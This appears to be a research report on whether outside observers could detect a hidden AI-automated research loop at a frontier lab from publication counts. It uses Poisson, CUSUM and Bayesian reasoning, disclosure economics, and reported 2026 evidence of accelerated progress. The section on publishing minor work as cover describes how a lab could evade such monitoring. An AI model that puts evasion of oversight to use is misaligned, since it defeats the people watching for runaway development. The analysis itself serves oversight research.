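The Poisson model is the simplest model of random counts. It assumes that papers appear independently of one another at a constant average rate. If a lab averages λ papers a quarter, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

so the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a count from its average, is the square root of λ. Large counts therefore vary less in proportion to their size.

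Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 64 papers over 21 quarters, or about three a quarter. At that rate, the chance that a given quarter has no papers is just under 5%, even if nothing at OpenAI has changed. The chance that at least one of the 21 quarters has none is 64%.

DeepMind's 969 papers come to about 46 a quarter, with a standard deviation of nearly 7. A 30% fall would remove 14 papers, or about two standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a quarter that low about 2% of the time.

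These figures are illustrative, because Strauss and colleagues added up fractions of papers and the Poisson model applies to whole events. If OpenAI's 64 came from 128 papers on which it had half the authors, it would have contributed to about six papers a quarter, and the chance of a quarter with none would be only 0.2%. Using a flat average is also a simplification, since Anthropic did not exist in the first year of the data.

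### Why real counts vary more

Papers are not released independently of each other, since a lab may publish several companion papers when it launches a model, and many teams rush to meet the same conference deadline. Suppose DeepMind released its papers in batches of four, at random times, and still averaged 46 papers a quarter. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) would be four times larger, so the standard deviation would double to about 14. A 30% fall would then be only one standard deviation, and chance would produce a quarter that low about one time in six.

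Nobody has measured this factor for a frontier lab, but four is plausible. The scientists in *Causal Impact of Web Browsing and Other Factors on Research Publications* (2020) averaged 2.68 papers in a year with a standard deviation of 3.19, so the variance was 3.8 times the mean. Some of that variance comes from differences in productivity between people, which don't show how much one group's output varies over time. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025) also found that the Poisson model allowed too little variation for its data on papers, citations and co-authors.

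*Scaling Phenomena in the Growth Dynamics of Scientific Output*, by Matia, Amaral and colleagues, followed 408 American and 508 European academic institutions from 1991 to 2001. Larger institutions grew more steadily, but size helped less than it would if papers were independent. The spread in growth rates was inversely proportional to the number of papers raised to the power of about 0.3, rather than the 0.5 expected for independent papers. DeepMind has 15 times as many papers as OpenAI, so its output should be almost four times as steady under the Poisson model, but only a little over twice as steady under this rule. If OpenAI's counts followed the Poisson model exactly, DeepMind's variance would be about three times its mean. Universities in the 1990s may be a poor guide to AI companies.

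The next table shows how far a lab's true publication rate would have to fall for an observer to have an 80% chance of noticing. A total counts as noticeably low if chance alone would produce one that low less than 5% of the time. The last column uses the negative binomial model, a common alternative to the Poisson that allows more variation.

| Lab and period | Expected papers | Fall needed, Poisson | Fall needed, four times the variance |
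|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one quarter | 3 | 93% | No fall is large enough |
| OpenAI, one year | 12 | 61% | 88% |
| DeepMind, one quarter | 46 | 35% | 60% |
| DeepMind, one year | 185 | 18% | 33% |

With four times the variance, OpenAI would have no output in about 24% of quarters by chance, so even an empty quarter would be weak evidence of a real drop. Counting over a full year makes a drop much easier to detect, but the observer has to wait for the year to end.

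### Choosing the baseline

The table assumes that the observer knows the lab's normal rate exactly, which is optimistic. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they watch for unusual rises in disease. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes a simple method that compares each week's cases with the average of the previous seven weeks. A German salmonella outbreak in 2011 pushed up that average, so the method would have missed a smaller outbreak soon afterwards.

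A baseline made from a lab's last few quarters would have the same weakness. If output declined slowly, the low counts would enter the baseline and begin to look normal. A longer baseline avoids this, but it may include years when the lab had a different publication policy.

Growth in the field makes the choice harder. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, found that the number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew by about 47% a year between January 2022 and November 2025 (Contaldi 2026). At that rate, a lab whose count stayed flat for a year would show no drop against its own past but a drop of about a third relative to the field. Salmon and colleagues recommend methods that model trend, seasonality and extra variance together. These methods need a long history, and a lab that publishes three papers a quarter provides little data for them.

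### An embargo can produce the same drop

Suppose DeepMind keeps doing research at a constant rate but starts to hold 30% of its papers for six months, as it might under an embargo on sensitive topics.

| Quarter | Papers released at once | Held papers released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the embargo | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| First and second | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Third and later | 32 | 14 | 46 |

The drop is temporary, as with any longer publication delay, and no surge follows it because the lab keeps holding new papers as it releases old ones. Over the two low quarters, DeepMind would publish 28 fewer papers than the expected 92, a shortfall of nearly three standard deviations under the Poisson model. An observer would correctly conclude that the drop was not due to chance, even though the research itself had not changed.

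Waiting to see whether the count recovers would help to identify an embargo, but it would take another half-year. If the lab's research doubled every year, the count would recover only partly, settling about 9% below where it would have been without the embargo. The papers themselves might be a better clue, because the models tested and the work cited in an embargoed paper would tend to already be six months old when the paper came out.

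Outside rules can cause drops too. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month because it was receiving more thin and machine-written work. A lab that posts all its papers through one or two people's accounts could appear to cut its output that month. Comparing the lab with universities and other companies would show whether a drop affected everyone, but not whether it came from the way one lab submits its papers.

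### Adding up small shortfalls

Change-point tests look for a lasting shift instead of a single odd count. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small shortfalls until they become hard to dismiss:

1. Estimate the lab's baseline mean and standard deviation.
2. Each quarter, work out how many standard deviations the count fell short of the mean. A count above the mean gives a negative shortfall.
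3. Subtract a fixed allowance, *k*, so that ordinary dips don't build up. The textbook *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting *k* to half the size of the shift one wants to catch quickly.
4. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, *h*.

new total = max(0, old total + shortfall − *k*)

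If DeepMind's quarterly count has four times the Poisson variance and drops to 32 and stays there, each quarter falls short by about one standard deviation. With *k* at 0.5, the running total grows by about 0.5 a quarter and passes a threshold of 4 in the eighth quarter, two years after the drop began.

Real counts would bounce around, so the wait would vary. A manual from the software company SAS gives average waits for different settings. These are for *k* = 0.5, with each period taken as a quarter:

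| Threshold *h* | Average time to a false alarm | Time to detect a fall of one standard deviation | Time to detect a fall of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 quarters (nearly 10 years) | 4.5 quarters (13 months) | 2.0 quarters (6 months) |
| 4 | 335 quarters (84 years) | 8.4 quarters (25 months) | 3.3 quarters (10 months) |

A 30% fall at DeepMind is two standard deviations under the Poisson model and one if the variance is four times larger. With the stricter threshold, the observer would therefore need between 10 and 25 months to detect it. Counting monthly instead would shorten the 10 months to between six and seven, but it would triple the rate of false alarms, and conference deadlines would distort the counts more.

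Public health researchers have tested such methods far more thoroughly than anyone has for AI labs. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* found no method reliable enough for a large surveillance system, because none caught most outbreaks without giving too many false alarms. Allowing for extra variance doesn't remove the trade-off. In *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, a negative binomial CUSUM gave fewer false alarms for the same sensitivity, but tended to signal later.

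Other change-point tests search a whole record for the date of a change. Contaldi fitted a growth trend to arXiv's monthly totals, tried a change in the growth rate at each possible month, and kept a change only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Contaldi found that submissions began growing faster at some point between December 2025 and February 2026. The paper is dated 27 October, at least eight months later, though the test might have detected the change somewhat sooner if someone had run it earlier. Contaldi couldn't distinguish another apparent change, in 2022, from the recovery after the pandemic. arXiv's totals are also far larger than a single lab's output. It received more than 40,000 papers in September 2026, whereas DeepMind averaged about 15 a month in Strauss and colleagues' data.

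### False alarms

An observer would probably watch more than one lab. Ten labs, four kinds of output (papers, code, weights and technical reports, say) and four quarters make 160 tests a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about eight will go off every year even though nothing has changed:

10 × 4 × 4 × 0.05 = 8

A database error or a new arXiv rule could also set off several alarms at once, and an observer might mistake them for independent confirmation of one another.

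A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but makes real drops harder to detect. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, each test would need a threshold of roughly 0.03%. Even under the Poisson model, DeepMind's count would have to fall by about half in a single quarter to trigger an alarm. OpenAI's count could never trigger one, because a quarter with a count of zero has a 5% chance of occurring even if its underlying rate hasn't changed.

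Requiring two low quarters in a row is more practical. If quarters are independent, the chance of two consecutive false alarms is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which cuts expected false alarms from eight a year to about 0.4. But waiting for a second quarter adds three months, and a six-month embargo would still trigger the alarm.

CUSUM has the same problem when it runs on 40 series at once. With the lower threshold, each series gives a false alarm about once a decade, so the whole set gives one nearly every quarter. With the higher threshold, the set would give one about every two years.

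Small labs may well cause many of these alarms. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* found that the diseases with the fewest cases had very low false-alarm rates, but as a group they produced the most false alarms because there were so many such diseases.

### Delays before anyone can count a paper

The latest counts are always incomplete. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) deals with the same problem for cases of illness that have not yet been reported to the authorities. Suppose a database usually has only 70% of a quarter's papers when the quarter ends. Forty-six papers would then appear as 32, an apparent 30% drop every quarter. The observer can correct for this by dividing by the usual fraction (32 ÷ 0.7 is about 46), but only if the database keeps adding papers at the same speed.

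Removing duplicates can also change the year in which a paper is counted. When Strauss and colleagues found a preprint and a published version of the same work, they generally kept the peer-reviewed version. If that version carries the later date, a paper posted in autumn and presented the following summer counts towards the second year. This could have a large effect on a single year's total at a lab with only a dozen papers.

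The next table adds up plausible delays for a 30% fall at DeepMind. The lengths of the first three stages are assumptions, and the row above the total uses the faster CUSUM result with the stricter threshold.

| Stage | Counting preprints | Counting conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and internal approval | 3 months | 3 months |
| Review and waiting for the conference | None | 7 months |
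| Indexing and matching authors to the lab | 1 month | 2 months |
| Enough low quarters to raise an alarm | 10 months | 10 months |
| Total | 14 months | 22 months |

With four times the Poisson variance, the totals would be 29 and 37 months. The delay also depends on why output falls. If managers stop approving papers, preprints disappear almost immediately, so the first stage no longer adds to the total. If researchers write less because they are busy directing AI agents, finished papers already waiting for approval will hide the change for a while.

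A lab's models could change a great deal in that time. In the training test that Clark described, Claude went from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up in eleven months, which is less than the shortest total in the table. The test covers a single narrow task, but one that bears directly on AI research.

If research ran at only twice its former speed, the lab would make 28 months' worth of progress in the 14 months before the preprint alarm. In the hypothetical explosion where successive doublings of software efficiency take twelve months, six, three and so on, the lab would have completed one doubling by then. An alarm based on conference papers would come at 22 months, when the lab would have completed three doublings and be about two weeks from the fourth.

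## How far should a noticed drop change an observer's belief?

A drop in a frontier lab's research output should usually make an observer only slightly more confident that the lab has a hidden research loop. With the illustrative numbers below, an observer who began at 10% would move to about 13%. The same drop would move the observer to about 61% if labs seldom published less for reasons other than a loop. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all became more secretive between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of competition.

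### Three cases

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. After a drop,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the drop is if the lab has a loop as it is if the lab has none. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

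Suppose 10% of labs have a loop, and the probability of a drop is 0.7 at a lab with a loop and 0.5 at a lab without one. Seeing a drop multiplies the odds of a loop by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, which raises them from 1:9 to 1.4:9, or from 10% to about 13%. In a group of 1,000 labs, 70 of the 100 with a loop would show a drop, and so would 450 of the 900 without one. Only 70 of the 520 labs with a drop, or about 13%, would therefore have a loop.

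Now suppose the probability of a drop at a lab without a loop is only 0.05. Then 45 of the 900 labs without a loop would show a drop. The ratio is 14, and 70 of the 115 drops, or 61%, would come from labs with a loop.

Steady output is evidence against a loop. With the first set of numbers, 30 of the 100 labs with a loop would show no drop, and so would 450 of the 900 without one. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the observer's belief should fall from 10% to about 6%.

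*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, so that seeing it changes no beliefs. A neutral signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a drop with a ratio of 1.4 is close to that.

### The inputs are guesses

None of these inputs comes from data. To estimate them properly, an observer would need the publication records of many labs known to have had a loop and many known not to have had one, and no such collection exists.

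The starting belief has to come from other evidence, such as what a lab's models can do. It matters a great deal:

| Belief beforehand | Output holds steady (ratio 0.6) | Drop, innocent drops common (ratio 1.4) | Drop, innocent drops rare (ratio 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| 10% | 6% | 13% | 61% |
| 30% | 20% | 38% | 86% |
| 50% | 38% | 58% | 93% |

The ratio depends most on the probability of an innocent drop, and 0.05 is almost certainly too low. If chance variation alone set off the alarm 5% of the time, embargoes, reorganisations and database errors would raise the probability above 0.05.

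The probability of a drop at a lab with a loop could also be well below 0.7, since automation gives a lab more results to publish and makes papers easier to write. If it were 0.3, and the probability of a drop at a lab without one stayed at 0.5, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 and a drop would be evidence against a loop.

A lab that expects rapid progress may choose to reveal more. On 22 November 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal pretraining metrics for the first time, according to 第一财经's *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026). The metrics concern perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki proposed perplexity as one way for the industry to track progress and set safety standards, and warned that an avalanche of basic advances in deep learning could begin as early as 2027. Sam Altman said OpenAI was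 becoming much more transparent about its pretraining. The published figures show how well the models predict text but don't disclose the methods OpenAI used to achieve those results.

The two probabilities are also linked, because a lab with a loop can still have an innocent drop. Suppose a loop causes a drop 40% of the time and innocent causes independently produce one 50% of the time. A lab with a loop then avoids a drop only if neither happens, so its chance of a drop is

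1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7

which matches the first case. If innocent causes become rare (5%) and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − (0.6 × 0.95) = 0.43. The ratio is then about 8.6 instead of 14, and the observer's belief should rise to 49% instead of 61%. To keep the chance at 0.7, the loop by itself would have to cause a drop about 68% of the time. The 61% figure is therefore generous in two ways, since it assumes both that innocent drops are rare and that loops have a strong effect on publishing.

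When several kinds of output fall together, an observer can multiply their ratios only if the drops are independent apart from their link to the loop. Two such drops, one in papers and one in code, each with a ratio of 1.4, would give a combined ratio of 1.96 and a belief of about 18%. But if a single new approval rule held back both the papers and their code, the second drop would add almost no evidence to the first.

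### When silence gives a company away

The chance that output drops at a company with no secret research acceleration depends on how readily such a company would keep quiet about its work. In the early 1980s, economists asked a similar question about sellers who know more than their customers, and at first concluded that they could not keep quiet for long.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least six", but may not lie. A sensible buyer assumes that "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes an unlabelled box is empty.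 Sellers know buyers think this way, so they reveal the true number.

Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but not misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about anything he withholds, so his best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose every AI lab could prove, with no downside, what share of its research was done by AI, and every lab wanted its government to think the share was small. The labs with the least automation would disclose their shares first. The average share among the silent labs would then be higher, so the next-least automated labs would want to distinguish themselves too. Eventually only the most automated lab would have no reason to disclose, and observers could infer from its silence that it was the most automated.

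This relies on the strong assumptions that disclosure is free, that outsiders can check it, and that they know the company has the information. Milgrom points out that under these assumptions the buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Claims about the speed of AI research would be hard to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. A lab's claim that AI has doubled the speed of its research is more like the doctor's claim, unless everyone agrees on how to measure research speed.

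Labs also have more than one audience. A government worried about a runaway loop might take a lab's silence as a sign that it had one, while an investor might take it as a sign that the lab had nothing impressive to show. A lab can't reassure both by proving how automated it is, so it is under less pressure to speak than someone selling apples.

### Why unravelling fails for AI labs

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose each apple is worth $1, every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and labelling a box costs $10. A seller who labels a box of 20 apples keeps $10 after paying for the label. If all the boxes with fewer than 20 apples are unlabelled, they contain 10 on average, so buyers will pay $10 for an unlabelled box. The seller with 20 apples therefore makes the same amount either way, and anyone with fewer does better to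 leave the box unlabelled. If a label cost $30, sellers would leave every box with fewer than 60 apples unlabelled.

Buyers in this example aren't fooled on average, but they no longer assume the worst. An unlabelled box might contain 2 apples or 19.

For an AI lab, the main drawback of disclosure is that it helps competitors. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas quoted by 许, points out that drug companies can publish findings and still protect them with patents, whereas AI companies often gain little from revealing technical progress. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta describes Google's transformer paper as a classic cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it.

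Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about them because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Without such control, an independent evaluator might have given a lab an easy way to prove its claims.

The cost of publishing a finding probably also rises with its value, which makes silence even harder to interpret. Suppose publishing one result would add $20 million to a lab's value in investors' eyes but cost it $5 million by helping rivals, while publishing a better result would add $100 million and cost $90 million. The lab would gain a net $15 million from the first and $10 million from the second. If keeping quiet were worth $12 million, the lab would publish the minor result and withhold the major one,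 so an investor would be wrong to assume that it withheld only disappointing results.

Unravelling also fails when observers are unsure whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that they can pretend not to have it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states more generally that unravelling fails when others are uncertain how much evidence someone has and that person cannot prove they have none.

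Suppose labels are free again, but half of the sellers have never counted their apples. An uncounted box contains 50 on average, so buyers no longer treat every unlabelled box as empty. Sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 apples can leave the label off and pass for sellers who haven't counted. The unlabelled boxes then contain about 41 apples on average, which is what buyers will pay for. Even if only one seller in ten hadn't counted, sellers who had counted fewer than about 24 apples would still leave the label off.

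Dye's problem applies to AI labs as well. A lab without a loop can't easily prove that it has none, because it would have to show that something is absent from a private data centre. A partly automated lab may not know how much faster its research has become, so it can say nothing and look the same as a lab with nothing to report.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats Verrecchia's and Dye's explanations as versions of one problem, in which a company knows its own cost of disclosure and outsiders don't. In Verrecchia's model the cost is the same for every company, while in Dye's it is zero for a company that has information and infinite for one that has none to disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues tested their version on managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied a lot between firms. Earnings forecasts are very different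 from research papers, but the uncertainty about costs is similar. When a lab goes quiet, outsiders can't tell whether it has a valuable secret, an unusually strong fear of competitors or nothing to report.

A lab's silence might reveal more if the consequences of staying silent were severe. Bertomeu and colleagues show that companies may disclose everything despite the cost if very bad outcomes are common enough, because even a company with poor results will bear that cost to avoid being mistaken for a disastrous one. If a government threatened to shut down any lab that couldn't rule out a runaway loop, a lab without one might accept losing some trade secrets to prove it. But this result depends on the setting. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which models companies whose information differs only in how old it is, any positive cost of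 proof prevents full disclosure.

### Patterns that would raise the ratio

An observer can learn more from a kind of drop that innocent causes seldom produce than from the mere fact that output fell. Several of Flyorov's advantages came from noticing a drop of this kind.

A gap in one topic is more suspicious if the lab keeps publishing on others, because staff cuts or a broken database would usually reduce the count for every topic. For an AI lab, the topic to watch would be training methods, although by 2026 labs had little published work on them left to cut. Competition could still explain the gap without any secret acceleration, since a lab has good reason to withhold the papers its rivals want most. The observer also has to choose the topic in advance, because checking many topics makes a false alarm likely.

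If named researchers stop publishing but stay at the lab, departures can't explain the drop in their output. The most likely innocent explanation is that the lab gave them different work, as Google DeepMind did with many of the AlphaFold authors. An observer can sometimes check this, because a researcher who used to write papers on training methods may turn up in the credits of a product or speak at a customer event. Researchers who disappear from public view altogether are more suggestive of secret research, but some of them will have become managers.

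Comparing the lab with its peers helps to rule out causes that affect the whole industry, such as safety concerns. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. 第一财经 reports that, in response, OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow development or hold models back. Anthropic had also recently postponed the pretraining of one model to strengthen its safeguards. If both companies released less in the following months, these concerns would be an obvious explanation.

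A drop at one lab but not its peers could still have an innocent cause, such as Meta's reorganisation in 2025 or DeepMind's struggle to finish Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026. Comparing labs can also hide real acceleration, because if several automated their research at about the same time and all published less, each would look normal beside the others. Universities would be a useful second comparison, because they face the same conference deadlines and database errors but have no frontier models to protect.

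A drop with no announced policy change is harder to explain than one that follows a new rule. If a lab announces a six-month embargo, an observer should expect a temporary drop whether or not the lab has a loop, so the drop adds little evidence. But a rule can exist for months before outsiders hear of it, as Google's did in 2023. An announced rule also doesn't exclude a loop, since a lab could adopt the rule to protect its loop.

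Finding all four of these features together would be much stronger evidence than a simple drop, but it would also be rare, even at labs that had a loop. Suppose the full pattern appears at 10% of labs with a loop and 2% of those without one. The pattern is then five times as likely at a lab with a loop, so finding it would raise a 10% belief that a lab has one to about 36%. Not finding it would be very weak evidence against a loop. The belief would fall only to about 9%, because 90% of labs with a loop wouldn't show the full pattern either.

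Even 2% may be too low, because the innocent explanations are not independent. A single unannounced ban on publishing training methods would create a gap in one topic, silence researchers who were still at the lab, affect only that lab and leave no public policy to explain the drop. DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers was close to this before the Financial Times reported it in April 2025. An observer who had seen all four features at DeepMind in early 2025 would have had a good case for a hidden loop, but the reported reason for the embargo was competition.

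### Publishing minor work as cover

A lab that knew outsiders were counting its papers could hide a drop by publishing minor work, and a simple count would miss it. Milgrom describes a related case in which a salesman has many facts to report but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. For a lab that wants to look ordinary, the most favourable papers are the harmless ones, which AI systems make easy to write. If half of the labs whose loop would have caused a drop hid it this way, the probability of a drop given a loop would fall from 0.7 to 0.35. With the probability of a drop without a loop still at 0.5, a drop would lower a 10% belief in a loop to about 7%, and steady output would raise it to about 13%. The observer could instead count only papers that explain a new training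 method well enough for others to reproduce it and improve a current model, because a lab could not keep that count up without giving its rivals something useful.

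## What did the public record show in 2026, while acceleration was being reported?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Outsiders learned this from the company's statements, from evaluators it let inside, and from people who talked to journalists, not from publication counts. Anthropic and OpenAI kept publishing during these months, including striking results in mathematics and cryptography, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence about its own acceleration private.

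### How the acceleration became public

METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing used for training, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

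The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

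METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, but it saw their scores and knew when most employees had gained access to each one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend. So an outsider with a complete record of released models' scores might still have missed the acceleration.

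METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed thought hiring was the biggest factor. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. People were still in charge of the research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". This counts as an internal research loop under the definition used here, though it was only partly automated.

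Anthropic released several much larger figures of its own. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's models. In an October securities filing, described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In its June essay, the company had reported a figure of eight times for a similar measure.

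A LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, helps explain why an increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in research speed. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, and every project needs a fixed amount of both. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they write. If they write eight times as much code, most of the extra must come from something else, such as trying out more ideas or writing more code for each idea.

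Still, doubling the overall rate of progress would take much more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing a lab trains it with and how efficiently the lab's algorithms use that computing. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

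0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. But researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so if labour and computing for experiments matter equally and the lab has no extra computing, labour has to increase by the square of that multiple, or four to nine times. Because the easiest improvements are made first, Cotra thinks labour may now need to increase about tenfold.

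The various figures are easy to confuse because people call all of them speed-ups:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 45 times | Daily code per Anthropic engineer in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 |
| About 12 times | How much faster staff said the best internal model made them, in informal polls in October |
| About 10 times | Cotra's rough estimate of the increase in effective research labour |
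| About 2 times | METR's estimate of how fast the models were improving, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

Anthropic's filings also addressed the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

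News organisations covered these findings widely. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate the day it came out, but more loosely, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs, including in AI research, had shocked their researchers. This was the only disclosure with much information about OpenAI, but it relied on unnamed sources and didn't estimate how fast OpenAI's research was going.

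People who follow the labs for a living were surprised. Lifland and colleagues, who publish forecasts of AI progress, called the amount of acceleration due to AI "very unexpected". Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies AI timelines, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If a drop in research output had revealed the acceleration, these people would have been among the most likely to notice. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because the companies had been reporting it publicly. Six weeks earlier, in its report on its Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. An outsider could therefore have learned more from Anthropic's own statements than from looking for a drop in its publications.

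Public test scores can also reveal acceleration, but not whether people or AI systems did the research behind it. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the capabilities index, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### What the labs published in the same months

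In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced some of the most impressive results that any AI company had published. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Mills, an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems.

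OpenAI also found faster ways to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. In October the company published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November it proved that, in the usual mathematical model of such calculations, the minimum number of steps is about *n* times the square root of log *n* (Andreas Maier, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, 2026). For a million data points, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the number of steps would fall by a factor of about 4.5. This comparison ignores constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain in practice.

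On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), an internal Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic also continued its interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reported that a single neuron in a network rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

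A rival could learn from the proofs and the cryptography papers that both companies had very strong internal models, but not how to train one. The interpretability paper is the kind of safety-related work Anthropic has always shared. OpenAI published pretraining metrics in November, but not its methods. The pattern in late 2026 therefore fits the prediction that a partly automated lab would publicize what its models can do but not how it made them.

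These examples can't show whether either lab's total output rose or fell. Strauss and colleagues' counts end in March 2025, seven months before Anthropic's progress sped up, according to METR. Ioannidis and colleagues' study of AI unicorns covers nothing after 2025. Anyone compiling a quarterly series for 2025 and 2026 would have to use the labs' own research pages, and the results would depend heavily on the counting rules.

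The four lattice papers, all released on one day, would by themselves have made the last quarter of 2026 look busier than usual, since Anthropic averaged about three papers a quarter in Strauss and colleagues' data. An observer counting announcements would have recorded only one. The Riemann proof is a bigger problem for such counts because it first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Measured by lines of public code, November 2026 might well have been Anthropic's most open month.

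Even a perfect count would not have helped much, because Anthropic publishes so few papers that only a very large fall would stand out within a year. It already published little research on making models more capable, so it could have stopped publishing such research entirely without causing a fall that large.

### Where public discoveries sped up

One way to avoid these problems is to count discoveries instead of papers, and to include everyone's. In August 2026 METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which looks for changes in the rate of discovery in many fields, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

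The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The annual pace in this table assumes that reports kept arriving at the same rate for the rest of 2026:

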